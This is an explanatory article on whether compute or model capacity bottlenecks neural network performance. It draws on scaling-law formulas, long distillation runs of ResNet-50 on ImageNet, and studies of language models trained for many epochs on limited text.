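# Does Training Compute or Model Capacity Limit Neural Network Performance?

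## What it means for compute or capacity to be the bottleneck

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training automatically adjusts them until the function's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. Networks have generally improved as builders used more computation to train them, and since at least 2018 researchers have argued over how much of the progress in AI comes from that growth in computation. Builders can use more computation to train the same network for longer or to train a larger one. If a network of fixed size keeps improving the longer it trains, then compute was limiting it. If it stops improving and only a larger network does better, the limit seems to be the network's capacity, although improvement can stop for other reasons too.

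### Networks, training and what training costs

A straight line, y = b + wx, is one of the smallest functions one can train. It has two parameters, b and w, and training means finding the values that bring the line close to a set of measured points. A language model works on the same principle but has millions or billions of parameters. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

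Training uses a score called the loss to measure how bad a prediction is. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the network was certain of the right token, and ln 32,000, or about 10.4, if it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An average loss of 2 over a long text means that the right token typically got a probability of about 0.14.

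In each training step, the network first makes predictions from a batch of text (the forward pass). The backward pass then calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their networks for 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each.

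The cost follows a simple rule. Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying some number by a parameter and adding the result to a running sum, so each parameter costs two operations per token. With N parameters the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it has to find slopes both for the parameters and for the signals that travel between layers. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens the training compute is

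C ≈ 6 × N × D

A network with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). The rule leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons a language model makes between tokens in the same passage. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked the rule against a fuller count for six networks of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

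Researchers also disagree on what belongs in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists this among the differences between the two studies. This choice matters little for large networks. The rule's restriction to dense networks, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, matters more. In a mixture-of-experts network, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, a small routing component selects a few sub-networks for each token and leaves the rest unused, so total size can grow tenfold while the compute per token hardly changes. For such a network, N has to be the number of active parameters.

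Suppose the compute budget for that 1-billion-parameter network doubles. The extra compute could go to a second pass (epoch) over the same 20 billion tokens, a single pass over 40 billion tokens, half of them new, or a 2-billion-parameter network trained on the original text. Each option uses 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, so the compute figure alone doesn't distinguish them, though their results can differ a great deal. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) applies the 6ND rule to training with essentially no repetition, where the number of tokens processed equals the number available. When text repeats, the two numbers differ, and compute depends on the number processed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) therefore tracks three quantities: parameters, unique examples, and total examples seen, including repeats.

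### Representational, storage and effective capacity

People use "capacity" in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Representational capacity is the range of functions that a network could compute under some setting of its parameters. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur illustrate it with polynomials. The model y = b + wx produces a straight line for every choice of b and w, so it will miss most points in a curved set however long it is trained. Adding a parameter for x² lets the model represent every parabola as well as every straight line.

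Storage capacity is measured in bits. A record of 100 fair coin tosses holds 100 bits, and no pattern in it helps predict the next toss. A trained network that gives each recorded toss a probability of 1 must store all 100 bits in its parameters, while one that gives each toss a probability of one half has stored none of them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) similarly define capacity as the most information a network can retain about its training data, across all possible datasets. They measured it by training on random token sequences, which a network can predict only by memorizing them, and got roughly 3.6 bits per parameter.

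*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defines effective capacity as the set of functions that a network and its training procedure can reach on at least one dataset. A narrower definition is more useful for asking what limits a particular network. In this sense, effective capacity is what the network learns from a given data mixture with a given training method. Under either definition, it can't exceed representational capacity, and it can fall well short because training is an imperfect search.

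A contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains illustrates how far training can fall short of what a network can represent. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, and they may train the parameters or set them by hand. The smallest hand-set entry has 10 parameters. The smallest trained entry on the leaderboard has 62, and *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57. The entries differ in design, so this isn't a clean comparison on a single network, and the trained entries have shrunk quickly from the 6,080 and 1,644 parameters of the first two. Still, ten parameters are enough to represent addition, and no entrant has trained a network anywhere near that small to do it.

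Arpit and colleagues point out that adding units to a network or training it for longer can raise its effective capacity. Training does not change the representational capacity of a fixed network.

### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues tied loss to size and data with a formula that most later work starts from:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss of a trained network is the sum of three parts. The first is the loss of an ideal predictor, which knows the true probabilities of the language. The second is the gap in loss between that predictor and the best possible network of size N, which has the best parameter values that exist for that size. The third is the gap between the best possible network and the trained one, whose parameter values come from one pass over D tokens.

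L₀ is the loss of an ideal predictor (Hoffmann and colleagues write it as E). It is above zero because text is never wholly predictable. Several words could reasonably follow "she opened the", and even an ideal predictor can't be sure which one the writer chose. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, and more data doesn't reduce it. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

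The decomposition so far is true by definition, but how each gap shrinks has to be assumed. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the two gaps shrink as powers of N and D respectively, and that the data term doesn't depend on the size of the network. They then estimated the formula's five constants from more than 400 training runs. These estimates are somewhat delicate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data, fitted the same formula again and got substantially different constants, and the published constants did not describe the reconstructed data adequately. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier fitted a different formula, which had no L₀.

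Outside the conditions of the original runs the formula can fail outright. Bryant and Liu list three failures. As the data shrinks towards nothing the predicted loss goes to infinity, when it ought to level off at the loss of pure guessing. A larger network always comes out better, although a large network on a small dataset can overfit, which means that it fits accidents of its training examples and gets worse on new ones. And the formula has no way to tell a repeated token from a fresh one. Their replacement sums three penalties,

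h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

where D now counts unique examples only and T counts all examples seen. The last term is the overfitting penalty. A further step keeps the predicted loss between the ideal value and the guessing value. On 18 tests of extrapolation to costlier runs or larger datasets, their version had the lowest typical error in 16. It has eight constants to fit, against five, and they stress that any one fit holds only for a given type of network, data source and training recipe. With fresh data in plenty the simpler formula remains a good guide.

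### Bottleneck as a test

Kaplan and colleagues use "bottlenecked" in a way that is easy to test. In their runs, performance improved predictably as long as model size (N) and dataset size (D) grew together, but showed diminishing returns when one grew while the other stayed fixed. The bottleneck is therefore the resource that improves performance most when it is increased and the others are held fixed.

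Suppose, hypothetically, that a network's size term is 0.30 and its data term is 0.05, and that doubling either resource reduces its own term by about a fifth. Doubling the parameters would then lower the loss by about 0.06, while doubling the fresh data would lower it by only about 0.01 for the same extra compute, so the network is short of capacity. If the two terms were swapped, it would be short of training. Someone who knew only the total compute used could not tell the two cases apart.

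Which resource is the bottleneck is a matter of degree, and the answer holds only for the model size and amount of data tested. In the first of these two cases, the data term would be the larger one after nine doublings of network size, an increase of about 500 times. Minimising the formula for a fixed budget C = 6ND gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means that one per cent more parameters lowers the loss as much as one per cent more data. At this compute-optimal split, neither resource is scarcer than the other, and the total budget is the only constraint.

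### Why longer training can give little

If doubling the training of a fixed network hardly changes the loss, the network may have reached its capacity, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

If the network has too few parameters, a larger one trained on the same data with the same recipe should do clearly better. A cruder check is whether the smaller network can memorize its training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image classifiers easily fitted training photographs whose labels had been replaced with random ones. A network that can do this has room to store its whole training set, so a plateau on new images is hard to attribute to a lack of storage.

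The data may also have run out, if the extra training only repeated the same examples. In Bryant and Liu's formula, the overfitting penalty depends on the number of unique examples but not on the number of passes, so repetition can't reduce it. Replacing the repeats with fresh examples, while keeping the number of steps the same, would test for this. A larger network may be the wrong remedy here. When Bryant and Liu trained small networks on 60,000 unique images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters, and larger networks had a higher loss.

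A poor training method can produce the same flat line. Zarechnev's tiny adding networks needed practice on sums with long chains of carries, which are rare in random examples. An early version of the training program removed the extra carry problems whenever accuracy rose. Accuracy then fell, the problems came back, and the cycle repeated, so more steps would not have helped. About one run in ten succeeded. When the program instead started with a larger share of carry problems and phased them out at fixed steps, all three runs succeeded, even though the network was one parameter smaller. Three runs are not many, but network size clearly wasn't the obstacle.

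Researchers working at large scale may also have mistaken a flaw in the training method for an effect of network size. Training programs usually make smaller adjustments to a network as a run nears its planned end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that if the planned length exceeds the actual length by more than about 25%, the network ends up noticeably worse, even with the same number of parameters and the same data. They argue that Kaplan and colleagues underrated short runs because they used one schedule for all their networks, and that this contributed to their advice to enlarge networks much faster than datasets.

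Finally, the network may already perform the task about as well as possible. Arpit and colleagues found that on MNIST a network with two layers of 4,096 units was very close to the best achievable performance. In such a case, more training, data or parameters won't improve the result. This is hard to establish for language because nobody can directly observe L₀, the lowest achievable loss. It is estimated in the same fit as the other constants and shares their uncertainty.

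Performance can also stay flat for a long time and then improve with more training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and then, after much more training, fairly suddenly finds the general rule. Zarechnev's networks got almost no complete sums right for about the first 20,000 steps, then rose above 90% within a few thousand more. Someone who tested whether compute was the bottleneck by doubling the training from 10,000 steps to 20,000 would have seen almost no improvement.

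These causes can overlap, and enlarging the network affects more than one of them. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach a given loss with fewer tokens, and Arpit and colleagues found that adding units reduces the number of passes needed to fit the data, up to a limit. So when a larger network does better, the smaller one was too small for that data and training method, but it might still have been able to represent the solution, as the hand-set adding networks show. If the same network does better with longer or different training, then it had spare capacity, and this inference is much firmer than one drawn from enlarging the network.

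## ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained for up to 9,600 epochs

ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 with 25.6 million parameters, which researchers have kept retraining without making it larger. It is usually tested on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation photographs that the network doesn't train on. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation photographs for which the network gives the right category the highest probability. Between 2015 and 2023, ResNet-50's best score rose from about 75% to 83%.

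ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small sets of parameters at many positions in a picture. One prediction takes about 4.1 billion operations, far more than two per parameter, so the 6ND rule for language models doesn't apply. If the network and picture size stay the same, training compute is still proportional to the number of pictures processed, so the number of epochs is a fair measure of it.

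### Better recipes for the same network

The original recipe trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. Every 30 epochs, it divided the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, by ten. This recipe reached 75.3% accuracy, and the version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, reached 76.1%.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a series of small changes one after another. Their baseline scored 75.87%, and adjustments for training on faster hardware raised this to 76.21%. A slight redesign of the network, with about the same number of parameters but up to 15% more arithmetic, gave 77.16%. Lowering the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in steps gave 77.91%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty in the right category, gave 78.31%. Mixup, which trains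 on blends of two photographs, gave 79.15%, but they also lengthened this run from 120 to 200 epochs. Training with a larger teacher network brought the final score to 79.29%. Longer training therefore accounts for some of the gain at the mixup step, and the redesign slightly changed the network itself.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the architecture unchanged and used no teacher model or extra images. Its three training recipes reached 78.1% accuracy after 100 epochs, 79.8% after 300 and 80.4% after 600. The 100-epoch recipe trained on images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which roughly halves the computation per image. It beat PyTorch's 90-epoch result by two percentage points, so that part of the gain needed no additional compute.

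Training for 600 epochs instead of 300 raised accuracy by about 0.6 points. This is more than chance variation, since 100 runs of the 300-epoch recipe with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Accuracy also rose from recipe to recipe on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of test photographs, so the improvement doesn't just come from tuning the recipe to the validation set. Similar results have since become common. For example, the ResNet-50 weights that *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) took from PyTorch score 80.9%.

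### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger and more accurate. An ImageNet label names only one category, but a teacher might give the same photograph a probability of 0.6 for "tabby cat", 0.3 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "lynx". Cho and Hariharan (2019) explain in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that high probabilities for several categories suggest the picture lies close to the boundary between them, which the label alone doesn't show.

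The loss measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p, summed over all categories:

KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero only if the two agree everywhere. If the student's probabilities in the example were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss would be about 0.16, and training to reduce it would lower the probability of "tabby cat", whereas training on the label would raise it towards 1.

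Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, applied this to ResNet-50, using a 152-layer teacher with layers twice the usual width. The teacher scored 83.0% and took about ten times as much compute to run. The student was a standard ResNet-50 except for slightly different normalization layers.

In each training step, the program cuts a random crop from every photograph in the batch. It then blends the crops in pairs by mixup,

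x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

with a λ that it draws at random between 0 and 1. Teacher and student both receive the identical blended picture. The teacher's probabilities become the target, and the program adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer. The original labels play no part.

Ordinary mixup blends the labels in the same proportion as the photographs, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% car gets a target of 0.7 and 0.3, whatever is still recognisable in it. Here the teacher classifies the blended picture, and its output is the right target even if the picture looks odd, because the aim is to copy the function the teacher computes. Beyer and colleagues call this function matching. They compared it with "consistent teaching", which uses the same crop for both networks but no mixup, and with a method that needs less computation because it computes the teacher's outputs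 once per photograph and stores them. With stored outputs, the student's crop may show only the dog's tail while the target is based on the whole dog.

The top-1 accuracies of Beyer and colleagues' students, along with their best runs on labels alone, were:

| Training target | 90 epochs | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (best run) | 76.59 | 78.08 | – | 78.15 | 76.59 | – |
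| Stored teacher outputs | 76.45 | 77.76 | 77.99 | 78.11 | 77.56 | 76.95 |
| Consistent teaching | 78.05 | 80.08 | 80.63 | 81.15 | 81.58 | 81.76 |
| Function matching | 78.00 | 80.30 | 81.17 | 81.54 | 82.18 | 82.31 |

Beyer and colleagues say that the student trained on the teacher's stored outputs starts to overfit after 600 epochs. Its final accuracy is nearly flat between 600 and 1,200 epochs, then falls by more than a point. The students with a live teacher were still improving at 9,600 epochs. Function matching has no advantage at 90 epochs, but at 1,200 it is as accurate as consistent teaching is at 4,800.

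The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into parameter adjustments, also affected how many epochs were needed. Adam, the usual choice in these runs, scales each parameter's adjustment separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how the slopes of different parameters vary together. Beyer and colleagues report that Shampoo matched in 1,200 epochs what Adam reached in 4,800. This holds fairly well for consistent teaching, where Shampoo got 81.44% and Adam 81.58%. For function matching, Shampoo got 81.67%, half a point below Adam's 82.18%, so the saving there was less than fourfold.

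The teacher, with 83.0% accuracy, produced a student with 82.31%. The often-quoted 82.8% is the accuracy of a student trained with a stronger teacher, which averaged the outputs of the original teacher and a copy that took higher-resolution images. That student scored 4.4 points above an earlier ResNet-50 trained on a larger dataset, and about two points above the previous record for the network.

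Over 9,600 epochs, the student processes about 12 billion images, and the teacher processes all of them too. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, and the teacher's forward pass takes ten times as much as the student's, the run with the 83.0% teacher used more than 400 times the compute of the original 90-epoch recipe.

### Longer training and a better target

The 82.8% came from the better training target as well as from training for 9,600 epochs instead of 90. When Beyer and colleagues extended training from 300 to 4,800 epochs, accuracy rose 1.9 points with function matching but fell 1.5 points with labels, using the same schedules and mixup.

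The likely reason is that a teacher can supply new targets throughout training. A network trained on labels gets the same 1.28 million labels in every epoch and eventually overfits, as language models can when trained repeatedly on the same text. Mixup can combine the 1.28 million photographs into about 800 billion different pairs, each blended in any proportion, and the teacher can give a target for every blend. In Bryant and Liu's formula, the number of unique examples then grows with the number of examples seen, so the network needs more compute rather than more data.

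Flowers102 is an extreme case, with only 1,020 training photographs. Beyer and colleagues' best ResNet-50 trained from scratch on its labels reached 66.4% accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with function matching reached 77.5% after 1,000 epochs, 92.8% after 10,000, 95.5% after 100,000 and 96.9% after a million, with no sign of overfitting.

However, their label-only runs on ImageNet exaggerate the teacher's benefit, because the best reached 78.15%, while Wightman and colleagues got 80.4% from labels with a better recipe. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *VanillaKD* by adding teachers to Wightman and colleagues' own recipes. At 600 epochs, the score rose from 80.38% with labels to 81.33% with a ResNet-152 teacher and 81.68% with a much stronger one. Using a teacher therefore added about one point for the same number of epochs. Training longer with a teacher added somewhat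 more. With a teacher that scored 86.47%, the student went from 81.64% at 600 epochs to 82.35% at 1,200 and 83.08% at 4,800.

### What the gains imply about capacity

A ResNet-50 with the right parameter values classifies 83% of the validation photographs correctly. Apart from small changes to its layers, the network could have done this in 2015, because training doesn't change what a network can represent. The earlier scores of 76% and 80% reflected the training methods known at the time, not the limit of the network's capacity.

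Researchers have mistaken insufficient training for a capacity limit in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Cho and Hariharan trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with teachers of increasing size, and its error rate rose slightly, from 30.24% without a teacher to 30.95% with a ResNet-50 teacher. They concluded that small students lack the capacity to mimic large teachers. Hao and colleagues later trained a ResNet-18 student for 300 epochs instead of 90, with an improved recipe, and its accuracy rose from 70.66% to 73.46%. They attribute the earlier weak results of plain distillation to insufficient training.

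The teacher behind the ImageNet record had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, so its outputs could have passed on information that the student's own training set doesn't contain. Beyer and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained a student only on pictures of food, with a teacher's probabilities for pet breeds as targets, and the student learned to classify actual pets with roughly 30% accuracy.

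But the larger dataset seems to explain little of the gain. The first five points, from 75.3% to 80.4%, came without a teacher or extra data. The earlier ResNet-50 had trained on ImageNet-21k and reached only 78.4%. Beyer and colleagues compared a student started from those pretrained parameters with one started from random parameters. The pretrained student was more than two points ahead in the shortest run, level by 1,200 epochs, and slightly behind at 4,800. Hao and colleagues tested this most directly, using two versions of one teacher. A ResNet-50 reached 82.35% with the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 81.97% with the version pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

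A larger share wouldn't matter much for the question of capacity, because 25.6 million parameters were enough to hold the information wherever it came from. The teacher's extra data matters for the claim that compute alone would have taken the network to 83%, but the label-only runs are already evidence against that claim.

A second worry is that Beyer and colleagues' ImageNet student never outperforms its teacher. Its accuracy levels off below 83.0%, perhaps because the teacher limits it, or perhaps because the student has reached its own limit. If the teacher is the limit, the experiment doesn't show how much better the network could do.

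A student can outscore its teacher. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, the student of Beyer and colleagues scored 87.2% against the teacher's 86.2%. Hao and colleagues' ResNet-18 slightly outscored its ResNet-34 teacher on ImageNet (73.46% against 73.31%), though that teacher was trained with an older recipe. Better teachers also improved the ResNet-50 student, up to a point. The 86.47% teacher was about 3.5 points better than Beyer and colleagues' original one, and its student was 0.9 points better at 4,800 epochs. An even larger teacher, which scored 88.39%, brought no further improvement in runs of up to 1,200 epochs. So the teacher somewhat limited the student in 2021, but by 2023 the limit was something other than the teacher.

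A student that doesn't match its teacher may lack capacity, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled a small ResNet into a student of exactly the same size, so the teacher's own parameters were a perfect solution. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training pictures after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. When the student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher parameters and 62.5% random ones, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With a quarter or less from the teacher, the optimizer settled on a worse solution, even though the student had enough capacity to match the teacher.

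This experiment used small CIFAR-100 images and measured agreement between student and teacher rather than accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found that the students that agree most with their teacher aren't always the most accurate, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two in language models. Still, the experiment shows that a student can stop improving well short of matching its teacher for reasons unrelated to size.

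If ResNet-50 has a ceiling near 83%, its design is responsible at least as much as its parameter count. Hao and colleagues trained ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, with the same teacher for the same 4,800 epochs. It reached 84.33%, more than a point above ResNet-50, which has more parameters. The teacher was also a transformer, which may have made it easier for ViT-S to copy. ConvNeXtV2-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, reached 85.03% after only 1,200 epochs. Size still matters within one design. ViT-T, a version of the same transformer with 5.7 million parameters, reached 78.11% under the same conditions as ViT-S, six points lower.

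Even when a network has unused capacity, training a larger one can be a better use of compute than training longer. Wightman and colleagues also ran their recipes on ResNet-101, which has 44.5 million parameters and needs nearly twice the arithmetic per picture. At 300 epochs it scored 81.3%, 1.5 points more than ResNet-50. Doubling the epochs for ResNet-50 took about as much compute and gained only 0.6 points. If the bottleneck is the resource that helps most when increased alone, it was size in this comparison, even though later training would bring ResNet-50 about three points higher. Returns were lower still in Beyer and colleagues' experiment, where going from 4,800 to 9,600 epochs gained 0.13 points. They accepted this because they wanted a network that takes little compute to use, and the trained student needs only about a tenth of the teacher's compute to classify a picture.

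## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

ResNet-50 overfitted when it saw the same labels too many times. Language models also overfit when compute outgrows the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training (the main training run on general text) grows fourfold. A developer with more compute and no new text can run more epochs or train a larger network. Either change usually helps at first but can eventually make the network worse on text it hasn't seen.

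### The worth of a repeated token

The best-known study of this case is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, released in 2023 and later published in a journal (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It included about 400 training runs that varied how often the text repeated, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. For the same compute, training for up to four epochs on repeated text gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. With more repetition, the benefit of extra compute eventually fell to zero.

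To describe this, they replaced the number of tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula with an effective number,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs. The constant R*, which they fitted to their runs, is about 15.4. Each further epoch is then worth about 6% less than the one before. They discounted parameters in a similar way when a network is large for the amount of unique text. For 10 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

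| Epochs | Tokens processed (billions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 16 | 160 | 106 |
| 40 | 400 | 152 |
| Unlimited | – | 164 |

If the data term in the loss is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens and 0.28 is the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues published, four epochs on 10 billion tokens leave that term only 2% larger than 40 billion fresh tokens would. After forty epochs, the term is 31% larger than it would be with 400 billion fresh tokens, and by then a repeated token is worth about 8% of a fresh one.

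In this formula, extra epochs can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Kim and colleagues found that too many epochs do raise it, and they point out that the 2023 study excluded most of its overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained networks of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and the same networks for one epoch on varying amounts of fresh text. If, for example, four epochs on 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on 3.4 billion fresh tokens, the 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have. Each repeated token was then worth 0.8 of a fresh one.

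In their runs, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value depended heavily on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Over eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth about 0.65 on average at 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing or less at 5 tokens per parameter. Their average value fell to one half after about

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D counts repeats. That is four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. So the four-epoch rule is a reasonable guide, but no single number of epochs suits every network. In separate runs on 1 billion unique tokens, the value of repeated tokens over four epochs fell from 0.81 for a 59-million-parameter network to 0.59 for one with 1 billion parameters.

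### Overfitting and the best network size

Any text contains patterns that recur in other text, such as grammar, and details that don't, such as a misprint or a phone number. Learning either lowers the training loss. A network learns many of the general patterns early because they appear in many passages. In later epochs, more of the remaining improvement comes from memorizing details, which the network can do up to its storage capacity. Given a similar passage in new text, it may then assign too much probability to the continuation it memorized and too little to the right one.

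In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on validation text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger networks reached their minimum sooner. Chai and Xiong found the same trend over a wider range of sizes. On a fixed body of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

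Bryant and Liu convert h, the sum of their three penalties, into a predicted loss with

L = L₀ + (G − L₀) × h/(1 + h)

where L₀ is again the loss of an ideal predictor and G that of pure guessing. If L₀ were 2 and G were 10.4, h = 0.1 would give a loss of about 2.8, h = 1 would give 6.2, and a very large h would give almost exactly 10.4. For small h, the loss is close to a simple sum of the penalties, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

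With unlimited passes over a fixed text, the penalty for too little training disappears. That leaves

h = a/N^α + c × N^γ/D^δ

where D counts unique tokens only. A larger N makes the capacity penalty smaller and the overfitting penalty larger. Setting the slope with respect to N to zero gives the size at which the two effects balance:

N* = (αa × D^δ / (γc))^(1/(α + γ))

Enlarging the network improves performance up to size N*, but beyond that it makes performance worse, even with unlimited compute. More unique text raises N*. With exponents that Bryant and Liu chose for illustration (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5, δ = 1), ten times as much text makes N* about 15 times larger. Stopping training early doesn't remove this limit, because L is already the lowest validation loss at any point in the run.

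Bryant and Liu also calculated the best way to spend a fixed budget when data costs money. With free data, the best plan was to train a 5.2-billion-parameter network for one epoch. At prices typical of expert-labelled examples, it was to train a 210-million-parameter network for about 1,250 epochs. The calculation illustrates the trade-off but isn't a forecast, because they chose the constants in the overfitting penalty to make it matter at this scale.

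### More compute with the text held fixed

The best network size depends on the training recipe, and a better recipe can change it a lot. When Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text with standard settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each.

They then also tuned weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. A parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it there, so weight decay makes one-off details harder to memorize. The best setting for the largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and closely followed

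L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The formula gives about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, so even an infinitely large network would gain only about 0.04 more. The limit of 3.43 is an extrapolation from four sizes, although it varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

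Compute can also go into an ensemble, a group of networks trained independently on the same text, whose outputs are averaged to make each prediction. Kim and colleagues found that three 300-million-parameter networks together beat the 3.43 limit for a single network. They estimated that an unlimited number of such networks would reach 3.34, or 3.27 if each trained for more epochs with less weight decay.

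Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. The expected squared error of an average of K networks is

shared error + (error of one network − shared error)/K

The shared error includes mistakes that all the networks make because they learned from the same data. The rest of the error comes from random differences between the networks, so averaging them reduces it. In the case analysed, with as many parameters as training examples and no noise in the targets, only the random part keeps growing late in training. Tests on real language models were consistent with this, as averaging four networks gave a loss 0.16 lower than a single network of twice the width for the same compute.

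The gains depend on choosing the training settings well. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. They first reproduced Lovelace and colleagues' method of dividing compute between model size and epochs, which kept weight decay fixed. Loss reached a low of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and rose with more compute. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate for each run and used ensembles, loss fell to 3.27 with the same compute and to just under 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. More compute helped again, but a tenfold increase lowered loss by less than 0.1.

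Kim and colleagues tested whether an ensemble succeeds because it has more parameters in total than any of its members. They distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks into a single network the size of one member. The distilled network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the estimated limit for a directly trained network of any size. As with ResNet-50, the small network could represent a better solution than ordinary training had found.

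Another option is to change the text between epochs, much as mixup changed the images used to train ResNet-50. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, overfit less on repeated data than ordinary language models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that altering the training examples can give an ordinary model similar resistance to overfitting without changing its design.

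### When performance improves again

Developers normally stop training when the validation loss rises, but sometimes the loss later falls again. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) with the first report of this "double descent" over training time in deep networks. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), 15% of the training labels were deliberately wrong and training lasted up to 4,000 epochs. The error on test photographs could fall, rise and then fall again.

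One explanation is that the network first learns the general patterns and then begins to fit the wrong labels, which worsens its predictions for similar pictures. Once it fits nearly all the labels, further training may find a smoother function that harms its other predictions less. The details remain uncertain, but *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) notes that the effect's strength in these experiments varied with the amount of label noise.

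Network size also affects whether longer training helps. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, only networks wide enough to fit the training set showed double descent over time. Training narrower networks for longer didn't reduce their test error, at least within 4,000 epochs.

Double descent can also appear as networks grow, with test error peaking at about the size where they can just fit the training set. Bryant and Liu's smooth formula has no such peak. They didn't see one in their experiments either, probably because they recorded the lowest loss so far and tested widely spaced sizes. Well-tuned weight decay can remove the peak, at least in the regression theory that Kim and colleagues cite, which may be why their tuned networks improved steadily with size.

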